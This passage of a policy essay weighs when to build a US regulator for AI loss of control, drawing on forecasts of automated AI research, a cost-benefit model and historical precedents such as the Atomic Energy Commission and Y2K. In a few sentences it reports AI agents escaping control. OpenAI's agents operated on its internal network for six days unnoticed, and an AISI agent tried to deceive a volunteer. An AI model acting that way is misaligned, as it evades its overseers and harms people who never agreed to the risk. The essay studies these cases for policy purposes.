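The time saved depends on the office keeping its people and being able to use what it learns. CAISI lost much of its head start when its directors left. Obernolte's bill to put the center into law would cause a different problem. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), a version of the text from June, would give the Commerce Department three months to appoint a director and let it pay up to 15 experts as much as the Vice President's official salary, a little under $300,000. But it would bar any government from regulating a company's related activities using information that the company gave the center.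 The center would learn how agents escape, but a later regulator might have to gather much of the evidence again.

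## How much depends on when dangerous AI arrives?

If a regulator takes three to six years to build, one that Congress started in early 2027 would be ready between 2030 and 2033. Some forecasters expect AI that can replace human researchers well before then, and others expect nothing comparable until the middle of the century. Both sides of the debate cite these forecasts, often without saying what event the date refers to.

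### What each forecast is a forecast of

None of the main forecasts dates loss of control itself. They date abilities that would make it more dangerous.

The AI Futures Project, whose best-known forecaster is the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, first forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive. This is AI so good that a leading company would rather fire all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. In April, the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median, the date by which he thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened, from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. One reason was that both now estimated that the length of software tasks AI can complete was doubling about every four months, rather than every five and a half.

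By August the group had two more ways to estimate a date, one extrapolating how much AI speeds up programmers and the other extrapolating the leading company's revenue. All three methods gave similar dates. A third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, put the chance of an automated coder at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, after lowering the model's figures to allow for mistakes he hadn't found. These forecasts assume that companies go as fast as technically feasible, so a pause or a strict law could make them wrong.

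Then in November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) changed many people's minds. The researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's confidential data and interviewing staff. They estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration and found no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck in the next year. But AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*.

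Five days later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. The term means roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Lifland's previous median forecast was about 2030.

A doubling of progress sounds modest. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why it may not be:

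1. A model's ability depends on the computing power used to train it, multiplied by how efficiently the developer's methods use that power. METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster. So the methods must have been improving perhaps two to three times as fast.
2. Better methods come from researchers' work and from computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, a company with the same computing power needs the *square* of that speedup in researchers' work, or four to nine times as much.
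3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speedup needed today is higher still, perhaps ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speedup from AI at about 12 times. Cotra writes that if the speedup keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

This is a serious argument, but outsiders can't check its starting point. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the reasons for attributing the speedup to AI. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the investigation and didn't see the unredacted report. The equal weights in the second step are a simplifying assumption, and employees may overestimate how much a new tool helps them.

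The November forecasts are also less independent than they look. Lifland and colleagues call METR's report their biggest source of evidence, and Cotra's essay is about the same report. In August, even the most aggressive forecast from Lifland's group gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress as much as METR's findings imply. Either AI has sped up progress more than the group expected, or METR's estimate is too high.

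In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

The technology writer Ramez Naam disagrees more strongly in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He draws on data about how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work, which is messier than a benchmark. At OpenAI, the length of real research tasks that AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than popular forecasts implied. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data because the company hasn't released comparable figures, so he and METR could both be right about different companies.

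Surveys of larger groups give much later dates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The report defines AGI as a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost.

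The wording probably makes those dates a little late, because people may take years to agree that something exists. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also criticizes the wording of the panel's questions. The AI Impacts survey shows how much wording can matter. Researchers in that survey gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. But they gave 2098 as the year when every occupation could be automated, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article. The survey's organizers can't fully explain the gap.

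| Event | Who | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI replaces a company's programmers | Halstead of the AI Futures Project (August) | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| AI replaces a company's researchers | Lifland and colleagues (November) | Probably 2027 |
| AI can do all white-collar work | Lifland and colleagues (November) | 35–65% before 2028 |
| An AI researcher that can advance deep learning | OpenAI's own target, reported by The Indian Express | March 2028 |
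| A general AI system that can also assemble a complex model car | The forecasting site Metaculus (late July) | October 2032 |
| Machines do every task better and more cheaply | AI Impacts survey (answers from late 2024) | 50% by 2042 |
| Most of a panel agree that AGI exists | Forecasting Research Institute (spring) | 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050, after allowing for the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century |

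OpenAI's date is a goal, and companies have reasons to announce ambitious goals, but their leaders have not done badly as forecasters. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI most, along with the general public. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. The spring panel also underestimated progress. Its experts expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks of about 3.4 hours 80% of the time, but METR measured a model at 3.1 hours before the survey had closed.

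This is a good reason to move the panel's dates earlier, but not to adopt the shortest forecast available. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes opinion swinging from short forecasts in early 2025 to scepticism later that year, then back to short forecasts in early 2026. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, also from 80,000 Hours, reviewed five groups of forecasters and found that all had shortened their estimates and none was especially reliable.

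### A simple model

Let T be the time from now until the danger arrives, and L the time needed to build a regulator. Let W be the time between officials accepting a warning and the danger arriving.

A regulator that Congress starts today is ready in time if T is longer than L. A regulator that Congress starts only after an accepted warning is ready in time if W is longer than L. So starting today makes a difference only if T is longer than L *and* W is shorter than L. Congress should then start now if

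P(T > L and W < L) × r × H > C

where H is the expected loss when the danger arrives, r is the share of it that a ready regulator would prevent, and C is the cost of having the regulator early.

Suppose L is five years, the middle estimate for a regulator that writes binding rules. The other figures are guesses. If the milestone in a forecast has a 10% chance of leading to $500 billion of damage, which is in line with Amodei's September warning, H is $50 billion. If a ready regulator prevents a tenth of that, it is worth $5 billion whenever it matters. Suppose it costs $100 million a year, the sum that the June draft of the FRONTIER Act would have given CAISI.

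The table's short forecast uses Halstead's August dates, and its long forecast uses the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. Both spread the probability evenly between the published dates, and the short forecast assumes that an automated coder will arrive eventually. The chance that warnings are too brief is also a guess. It is lower in the long forecast because slow progress leaves more time for incidents to accumulate.

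| | Short forecast | Long forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Danger arrives within five years, before any regulator is ready | 68% | 8% |
| Danger arrives later | 32% | 72% |
| Chance that the accepted warning is shorter than five years | 90% | 50% |
| Chance that starting now beats waiting for a warning | 29% | 36% |
| Expected saving from starting now | $1.4 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Years of the office that this would pay for | 14 | 18 |
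| Chance that the danger arrives in the sixth year | 4% | 1.5% |
| Expected loss from starting one year later | $200 million | $75 million |

In the model, the long forecast gives an early start a slightly better chance of helping, because a regulator that Congress starts now would almost certainly be ready when the danger came. The drawback is that the government would probably have to pay for the office for much more than 18 years before it was needed, since on the panel's forecast AGI doesn't become more likely than not until the late 2050s.

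Congress can also start next year. A one-year delay does harm only if the danger arrives in the sixth year, when a regulator started now would be ready and one started a year later would not. The delay saves $100 million under either forecast. It loses $200 million under the short forecast, so Congress should start now, but only $75 million under the long forecast, so Congress can wait.

But an official who reasons this way every year ends up waiting for a warning. Under the long forecast, the saving from starting now would double to $3.6 billion if warnings were always brief, enough to pay for the office for 36 years.

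An early start is most valuable to someone who expects the danger soon after a regulator could be ready. A forecaster who spread a 60% chance evenly over 2032 to 2035 would put 15% on the sixth year. By that estimate, a one-year delay would lose $750 million.

If dangerous AI arrives as early as 2027, however, nobody can build a regulator in time, since even the fast estimate is 27 months. The useful tools would be existing ones, such as the export controls the administration used in June, and duties that Congress can write directly into a statute. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees signs that whistleblower protections, incident reports to Congress and "kill switches" could win large majorities in both parties, perhaps enough to overcome the president's veto. Those measures don't need a new agency, though someone would have to review the incident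 reports.

The time it takes to build a regulator can matter more than the date work starts. In Halstead's forecast, dangerous AI has an almost 20% chance of arriving in each year through 2029 and a 4% chance in each year after that. If Congress could build a regulator in 27 months, a one-year delay would cost about $850 million, more than four times as much as the same delay to a regulator that takes five years to build. Hiring people early to shorten the building time is therefore worth most to someone who expects dangerous AI fairly soon.

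The model treats the danger as a single event, which makes very short timelines look worse for a regulator than they are. If powerful AI arrives in 2027 and nothing irreversible happens, companies will keep building more powerful systems, and an agency that was too late for the first systems could still be ready for later ones.

The results depend even more on the assumed chance of catastrophe. Switching from the short forecast to the long one cuts the loss from a year's delay by a little over 60%. Lowering the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 1% cuts it by 90%, and a year's delay then looks sensible on either forecast. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts and superforecasters differed about eightfold on the chance of human extinction. The cost of early rules matters just as much. If they cost companies and their customers $1 billion a year, they would fail the test on both forecasts,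 while a $100 million office would pass on the short one.

### Who decides that the warning has come?

W depends on officials accepting the warning, and the November reports show how hard that could be. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI progress. The company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra thinks METR's findings show that it already has.

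METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) raises a similar doubt about the company's early warning threshold. METR agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

Anthropic wrote the thresholds, holds the data and decides what to publish. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The redactions may be the right decision, but they mean an official outside the company would have to trust someone else's report that the warning had come. The 50% in the long column could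 easily be too low.

### The same timelines, different policies

The most familiar use of long timelines is Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that governments can respond to dangers as they appear.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now runs the research center CSET, argued in a 2025 essay that even people with supposedly long timelines had begun to expect human-level AI within a decade or two, which is soon for a government. *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (Pariser, 2026) quotes her telling a conference this autumn that "long timelines aren't what they used to be." The spring panel's forecast supports her, with experts giving a one-in-five chance of AGI by 2039. That is 13 years away, less time than the 19 years OSHA took to finish its slowest standard.

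Amodei responds to short timelines differently. In his September essay, he asked AI companies to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI supported the call, while Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed. In the model's terms, a slowdown lengthens T, while an early start on a regulator shortens L. People who expect the danger within a year or so naturally prefer to lengthen T. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Paul Christiano, who left CAISI in the summer, also wants a pause. According to Zvi, Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months at the present pace.

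But someone can expect fast progress without supporting a regulator. Dean Ball, who helped write the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, has long taken seriously the possibility that very powerful AI will arrive soon. Yet he opposed California's SB 1047 and proposed that private bodies licensed by the government oversee developers, who would get protection from some lawsuits in return. In 2024 he and Kokotajlo, who had taken opposite sides on SB 1047, co-wrote an article calling for more transparency from AI companies.

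Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for years that today's methods are a long way from general intelligence, but in May 2023 he told the Senate that the country needed a cabinet-level organization for AI. He was worried about misinformation and unreliable systems already in use, so his support for an agency didn't depend on general intelligence arriving soon.

### Do the dates drive the policies?

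Timelines do not seem to drive policy views, since the groups in the spring panel that expected faster AI progress were also more optimistic about its effects. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median superforecaster expected AI to reach 80% success on eight-hour software tasks in 2028, the median expert in 2030 and the median member of the public in 2037. Yet 70% of superforecasters and 58% of experts expected AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public.

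Four in five Americans also want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development, according to polling Wiblin cites. So the public, which expects the slowest progress on that measure, wants rules anyway. This is weak evidence about individuals, because experts differ from the public in many other ways, such as having careers that depend on AI.

In the AI Impacts survey, by contrast, forecasts got shorter as worry grew. Between 2023 and 2024, the date by which researchers expected machines to outperform people at every task moved from 2047 to 2042. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power rose from 5% to 10%, Portfolio reports. A third factor, such as more impressive models, could have caused both changes. Separating cause from effect would require comparing each person's forecast with their views on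 a regulator, which neither survey does.

The AI Futures Project is an interesting test because its forecasts changed so much in one year. It published proposals for domestic AI regulation on August 5, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on September 30, both before METR's report. The new forecast in November made the group's demands more urgent, but the group already wanted to slow frontier AI development. Its members might fairly say that forecasts of 2028 to 2030 were early enough to justify slowing it.

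Some people may also choose a forecast that suits the policy they already prefer. Opponents of regulation have a motive to find Naam's data convincing, and people who want a pause have a motive to trust a report whose evidence is mostly secret. But Kapoor and Narayanan changed their policy advice in 2026 mainly because agents had escaped, and Clayton seems to have done the same.

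## Have oversight bodies been created before the harm they were meant to prevent?

Governments have several times put an office in charge of a danger before the feared harm occurred. Their powers have varied widely. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) owned the country's nuclear fuel and decided who could build a reactor, while NASA's asteroid office monitors the sky and has nobody to regulate.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

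The bombings of August 1945 showed that nuclear energy could kill people on an enormous scale, but nobody had seen an accident at a civilian power plant, because no such plants existed. The War Department drafted a bill that would have given the government, and possibly the military, complete control of atomic energy. The vast majority of the Manhattan Project's scientists opposed it, according to the Nuclear Museum. Congress passed a compromise in July 1946, and five civilian commissioners took over the nuclear program on January 1, 1947, about 17 months after the bombings.

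In 1954 Congress let private companies build reactors and told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to encourage their construction and to protect the public from the hazards. The AEC also went on making weapons. Walker (2000), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1999*, calls these jobs "in many respects inseparable and incompatible." The hurry to develop nuclear power came largely from a fear that the Soviet Union would get ahead. One commissioner spoke of a "nuclear power race," and another worried that "unnecessary regulation" would end the technology before it got started.

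The AEC knew little about reactor safety. Engineers weren't sure, for example, how radiation would affect the materials inside a reactor. The AEC therefore judged each application separately and let companies start building before they had answered every safety question.

In January 1956 a group of utilities applied to build an advanced type of reactor on Lake Erie, within thirty miles of Detroit. The Atomic Energy Commission's outside safety advisers reported that there was too little information to be sure it could run there without endangering the public. While the application was still under review, the commission's chairman told Congress he planned to attend the groundbreaking. The commissioners granted a conditional permit that August by three votes to one, and refused to give the governor of Michigan a copy of the advisers' report. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the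 reactor's coolant and some of the fuel melted, though nobody was hurt.

After the 1956 dispute, a congressional committee considered splitting the AEC. Its staff advised against this, mainly because they thought an agency that only regulated would struggle to recruit qualified people. Congress settled for smaller reforms, such as public hearings and publication of the advisers' reports. By 1974 supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that different agencies should promote and regulate it, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Our History*. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) reports that President Ford signed the law creating the commission that October.

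The United States had reactor experts in government before it had many reactors, and supporters of an early AI regulator want the same for AI. But one agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and Congress took about 18 years to separate the two roles, even though some members had noticed the conflict almost at once. CAISI has a milder version of this conflict because it belongs to the Commerce Department, whose main purpose is to promote American business.

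### The NIH and recombinant DNA

By the early 1970s biologists could splice DNA from one organism into another, a technique known as recombinant DNA. They often put the DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and some feared they might accidentally cause an epidemic. They had no evidence that this would happen, and nobody had fallen ill.

In July 1974 a group led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists to put off certain experiments. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American biomedical research, to set up a committee on the risks. The NIH created the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) that October, according to a National Academies timeline. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, and recommended matching the precautions for each experiment to its "perceived hypothetical risk,"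 in the words of the Congressional Research Service (1982).

The NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) had to write rules without any data on harm. Donald Fredrickson, the NIH's director at the time, writes in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that it succeeded in "scaling conjectural hazards by parliamentary procedure." In June 1976 he issued guidelines that ranged from ordinary laboratory practice to airlocks and protective clothing. They were not law, but a scientist who ignored them could lose NIH funding.

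Fredrickson had wanted guidelines instead of regulations partly because guidelines would be easier to change. He admits that they needed revision within six months. The molecular biologists who wrote them had not consulted enough experts on infection, who could have told them that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. But the guidelines included no procedure for revising them, and public hearings, legal reviews and environmental assessments followed. The new version took effect in January 1979. In the thirty months before that, the old rules had barely changed and had delayed a great deal of research. The new version exempted many experiments, relaxed the precautions for others and provided for the rules to end once they were no longer needed.

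Congress meanwhile considered twelve bills to regulate the research. It passed none, partly because scientists lobbied hard against them. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, Fredrickson worried that the bills would leave researchers with inflexible national laws based on fear instead of evidence. He was probably right, since even guidelines that he could rewrite himself took two and a half years to relax.

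But the NIH also helped show that the fear was exaggerated. Its scientists planned an experiment to test whether *E. coli* carrying a virus's DNA could infect mice. Opponents sued to stop it, but a court let it go ahead in 1978, and the bacteria turned out to be far less infectious than the virus itself. Fredrickson thought the affair had provoked a "dangerous overreaction," but still concluded that "uncertainty of risk, however, is a compelling reason for caution."

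The system worked less well later, when the RAC also oversaw gene therapy. In 1999 an 18-year-old, Jesse Gelsinger, died in a trial that used a modified virus. The NIH then found that researchers using the same kind of virus had reported only 39 of 691 serious side effects as its rules required. The threat of losing funding had made biologists follow laboratory precautions, but it had not made them reliably report harm to patients. Voluntary guidance might likewise fail to get AI companies to report incidents.

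### Britain's embryo authority

In July 1978 an Englishwoman, Lesley Brown, gave birth to the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg in the laboratory. The fears that followed were mostly moral. People worried that scientists would grow human embryos for experiments, clone people or mix human and animal cells. More evidence could not have settled whether these things were wrong.

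In 1982 the British government asked a committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock to recommend a policy on embryo research. Its 1984 report called for a licensing body and a ban on keeping embryos alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days, about when the body's main axis begins to form. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 in favour of a bill that would have ended embryo research, but opponents delayed it until it ran out of time.

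That threat gave researchers a strong reason to want a regulator. The Medical Research Council and the obstetricians' professional body set up a voluntary licensing authority in 1985, and scientists campaigned for a permanent one. Parliament passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act in November 1990. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) took up its full powers in August 1991, seven years after Warnock's report. It inspects clinics and laboratories, and creating a human embryo outside the body without its licence is a crime.

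When Parliament adopted the 14-day limit on embryo research, nobody could keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for anywhere near that long. In 2016, teams in Britain and the United States reached 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the limit. Lawmakers had written the rule 25 years before anyone could break it. This is strong evidence that rules written in advance can work.

Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research worked because anyone can count days. An AI law could use an equally simple number, such as the computing power used in training, but that number is a much poorer guide to what a model will do. The embryo limit also prevents some useful research. In 2024 the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority itself recommended extending it to 28 days, because researchers could learn about miscarriage and birth defects from the days after 14.

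The HFEA has not prevented every mistake in the clinics it licenses. In 2002, a clinic in Leeds turned out to have used the wrong man's sperm, and a white couple had mixed-race twins. The authority has also been hard to abolish. In 2010 the government planned to close it and give its work to other bodies, but dropped the idea three years later.

### NASA and asteroids

Astronomers can estimate how often asteroids hit Earth, so governments had much better evidence about them than about any other danger discussed here. In 1994 astronomers watched pieces of a comet crash into Jupiter. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90% of near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide within ten years, a goal it reached slightly late. In 2005 Congress told it to find 90% of those over 140 metres by 2020, and NASA missed that target by a wide margin.

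In February 2013 an undetected asteroid about 20 metres wide exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, injuring about 1,500 people, mostly with flying glass. The next year NASA's inspector general criticized the agency for having a single official manage a loose collection of asteroid projects. NASA set up the Planetary Defense Coordination Office in January 2016, 18 years after it began this work.

The office pays for searches, coordinates with other agencies and other countries, and warns the public. It also tests defences. In 2022 a NASA spacecraft deliberately hit a small, harmless asteroid and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour.

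NASA's handling of the asteroid 2024 YR4 shows how an office can respond responsibly to an uncertain warning. In February 2025 NASA put the chance that the asteroid would hit the Earth in 2032 at 3.1%, the highest it had ever published for an object of that size. Within days, more observations had cut the figure to almost zero. NASA published the estimate as it rose and as it fell, and hardly anyone called the episode a hoax. An AI office could publish its assessments in the same way, but others would find them much harder to check, because nothing about AI is as predictable as an asteroid's orbit.

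### Commercial spaceflight: an office without passenger rules

Private space launch is the closest precedent for giving an office responsibility while withholding some of its powers. In 1982 a Texas company launched the first privately funded rocket to reach space. It needed approvals from several federal agencies, none of which was responsible for overseeing private launches. In February 1984 President Reagan ordered the Transportation Department to take the lead, and in October Congress gave it the power to license launches. The department's launch office later became part of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

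The main fear was that a rocket would fall on somebody. Government rockets had often failed, so the danger was well understood, though no private launch had hurt the public. Treaties also made the United States liable for damage abroad from private American launches, which gave it a reason to supervise them. The first licensed launch took place in March 1989, more than four years after the law. Companies still have to show that a launch won't endanger uninvolved people or property, according to GAO.

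In 2004 SpaceShipOne became the first private spacecraft to carry a person into space. That December Congress extended the office's responsibility to the safety of people on board, but the same law barred it from writing most rules to protect them for eight years. The FAA's *Human Space Flight* page describes Congress as having "both given and restricted" the agency's authority. Companies have to tell passengers in writing what the risks are and that the government has not certified the vehicle. Passengers also give up the right to sue the company and the government.

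Supporters call this bar the "learning period." Congress planned to end it in 2012, after eight years, but extended it to 2015, then 2023, and then several more times. It now runs until January 1, 2028, by which time it will have lasted 23 years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (2026, updated November 17).

The case for the bar on FAA regulation resembles the case for waiting on AI. *ASD Learning Period and Informed Consent*, a paper from the advocacy group Alliance for Space Development, says that early aviation improved quickly without rules, and that regulators later banned "proven unsafe practices rather than imagined practices." Congress wrote this idea into the law as an exception that lets the FAA regulate a design or practice if it has killed or seriously injured someone on board, or contributed to an event that could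 easily have done so.

The exception has applied once, in 2014, when Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo broke up during a test flight, killing one pilot and injuring the other. The FAA wrote no new rules. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025), the law didn't require any, and the accident investigators hadn't recommended any. Such a law is weaker than one that requires an agency to act after an accident.

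It's also unclear how much anyone has learned, because companies rarely flew for most of the period. GAO counted four licensed operations with people on board in 2018, one each in 2019 and 2020, and 12 in 2023. By May 2025 there had been 51 in all. One of the 36 suborbital flights had ended in a death, and none of the roughly 15 orbital flights had. That record is good but short. Even if one orbital flight in six killed somebody, there would be about a 6% chance of 15 flights without a death. NASA, by contrast, can set a safety standard because it is the customer, and it requires companies that carry its astronauts to show that the estimated chance of losing a crew is at most 1 in 270.

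The companies' other task was to agree on safety standards that the FAA could draw on. In 2023 the FAA found their progress "not as advanced as expected," and said that it and the industry were ready for a new safety framework. An independent review by the RAND Corporation also recommended letting the bar expire. But the FAA's industry advisory committee said that the spaceflight operators among its members unanimously considered the learning period crucial. In 2025 another industry committee found no urgent need for a new framework and said that standards were developing slowly because the industry was growing slowly. The FAA had drawn up signs of readiness but admitted that it had no specific way to measure them, so there was no agreed test to settle the dispute.

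Any rules will also come well after the bar ends. The FAA formed its industry committee in April 2023 and expected to finish the rules in about five years. The committee took two of those years, so if the remaining steps take three, a final rule would come around the start of 2031.

Still, the bar may have been reasonable for passengers, since they choose to take the risk and none had died by November 2026. AVweb's *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules* reports that the launch office proposed new rules in November on when operators must abort a flight, and that it is hiring more staff. So the office won't have to start from nothing if Congress lets the bar expire, although industry advisers doubt that it has the money and people to regulate passenger safety as well.

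Congress never made the office wait to protect people on the ground. That comparison matters most for loss of control because the people most at risk from an escaped agent, like those under a rocket's flight path, have not agreed to the risk. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, nor had the volunteer whom AISI's agent tried to deceive agreed to take part in AISI's. Spaceflight is therefore a good precedent for letting willing customers take risks with a new product, but a poor one for waiting to regulate systems that can harm people who never agreed to the risk.

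### Y2K: prevention or false alarm?

To save memory, programmers had long stored years as two digits, which meant many computers would read 2000 as 1900. Unlike the other dangers, the Y2K bug would occur on a known date, and anyone could test for it by setting a computer's clock forward. People feared that failures would spread through banks, power grids and telephone networks.

In February 1998 President Clinton created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, led by John Koskinen, a former budget official. It had just under two years before the deadline, although agencies and companies had already begun repairs. It had no power over private companies, so it worked through federal agencies and trade associations that collected information from their members. Many companies were afraid they would be sued if they admitted problems. That October Congress passed a law that generally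 kept their statements about Y2K readiness from being used against them in court. Companies would have the same fear about reporting AI incidents, so an office collecting those reports might need a similar law.

The federal government spent about $8.5 billion on Year 2000 computer repairs, and the Commerce Department estimated the cost to the whole country at about $100 billion. Little went wrong on January 1, 2000. The most serious known failure in the United States interrupted information from some spy satellites.

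The quiet New Year doesn't show whether the Y2K repairs were a success or a waste of money. Suppose someone thought there was an even chance that the bug would have caused a disaster without repairs. If the repairs were certain to work, January would have been quiet whether or not the danger was real, so the quiet should not change that person's estimate.

Italy and South Korea prepared much less for Y2K than the United States did, and had few problems. Only 28% of American schools had finished repairing their most important systems by September 1999, yet schools also had few problems. The economist John Quiggin used evidence like this to argue that much of the spending was unnecessary, and that fixing systems after they failed would often have been cheaper.

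Defenders of the repairs reply that countries that started late depended less on computers and could use software that others had already fixed, and that the fault was real because engineers had repeatedly found it in tests. Both sides are probably right about different systems. A school could survive a week without its payroll software, but almost every large bank and telephone company made repairs, so nobody knows what would have happened if they hadn't.

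An AI regulator could end up in the same position. If it opened in 2030 and no catastrophe followed, supporters would credit the regulator, and opponents would say there had never been any danger. Y2K suggests that the regulator should record the faults its inspectors find and what those faults could have done. It should also define success carefully because, unlike Y2K, AI risk has no set date after which it will have passed.

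### What AI has in common with these cases

These bodies came early, perhaps because outsiders could see the activity, the people doing it cooperated, the body's job was narrow, or the government had strong control over the activity.

| Body | Could outsiders see the activity? | Did practitioners cooperate? | Was the job narrow? | What hold did the government have? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Commission | Yes, reactors are large and fixed | Yes | No | It owned the fuel |
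| Recombinant DNA committee | No, the work used ordinary laboratories | Mostly | Yes | It funded most of the research |
| Embryo authority | Clinics yes, research less so | Yes | Yes | Criminal law |
| Launch office | Yes | Yes | Yes | Licences, and later NASA's contracts |
| Y2K council | No | Mostly | Yes | Little over private firms |
| Asteroid office | Yes, through telescopes | Yes | Yes | It funded the search |
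| An office for AI loss of control | Data centers yes, what agents do no | Partly | It could be | Little so far |

Cooperation from the people being regulated is the only feature common to every case, and most of it was self-interested. Biologists wanted national guidelines because towns such as Cambridge, Massachusetts, were starting to regulate their laboratories. Embryologists feared a ban, rocket companies were tired of dealing with many agencies, and nuclear companies would not build plants without government insurance.

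AI companies have some of the same motives as the biologists. They face state laws and lawsuits, and Congress could pass something stricter. OpenAI now supports independent audits, and the companies have let in some outside investigators and signed the White House Accord. But they are competing for a much larger prize than the biologists were, and they control what the investigators see. Berg's group could ask the whole field to stop certain experiments and expect most scientists to comply. When Amodei asked AI companies to slow down, some of his rivals agreed and others did not.

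A bigger problem is that AI activity, unlike a launch, can go unnoticed. OpenAI's agents worked on its internal network for six days before a security alert led staff to investigate. The biologists' work was also hard to see, but the NIH made up for that by controlling their funding. Private investors pay for frontier models, so the government would need Congress to give it a right to inspect, or would have to attach conditions to its own purchases.

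A narrow mandate is the easiest feature to copy. The AEC had the broadest mandate of the six bodies and was the only one that Congress broke up. An office responsible only for AI agents that act outside their developers' control would have a mandate closer in size to the launch office's than one responsible for all the effects of AI, from jobs and copyright to children's chatbots.

### The bodies nobody remembers

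These six cases are a biased sample, because people looking for precedents find bodies that lasted or dealt with something famous. A body set up for a harm that never came usually closes, and few people besides historians remember it.

In the 1960s, the US government set up an Interagency Committee on Back Contamination to protect the Earth from germs that astronauts might bring back from the Moon. The crews of Apollo 11, 12 and 14 were quarantined for about three weeks after leaving the Moon, and NASA then dropped the precaution because the Moon had turned out to be lifeless. The historian Dagomar Degroot has found that the quarantine leaked, so it probably would not have contained a dangerous organism. The committee started early, had a narrow task and government funding, and its experts cooperated, but it might still have failed if the danger had been real.

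There is also an opposite bias, because people remember false alarms that do harm. In 1976 the government vaccinated about 45 million Americans against a swine flu epidemic that never arrived, and several hundred of them developed a paralysing nerve disorder. Critics of precaution still cite that program, but few mention warnings that governments investigated and quietly dropped.

A fair test would list the dangers people raised at a given date, whether or not harm followed, and compare those that got an early office with those that didn't. This list would be very hard to make, because nobody records most of the offices that a government decides not to create. The twelve failed bills on recombinant DNA are a rare exception, and they support the case for waiting.

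In a 2007 paper in *Risk Analysis*, Steffen Foss Hansen and colleagues examined 88 cases, mostly about health and the environment, that critics had described as regulatory false alarms. They concluded that only four were false alarms, including the swine flu program. In many of the others, the risk was real or scientists were still debating it.

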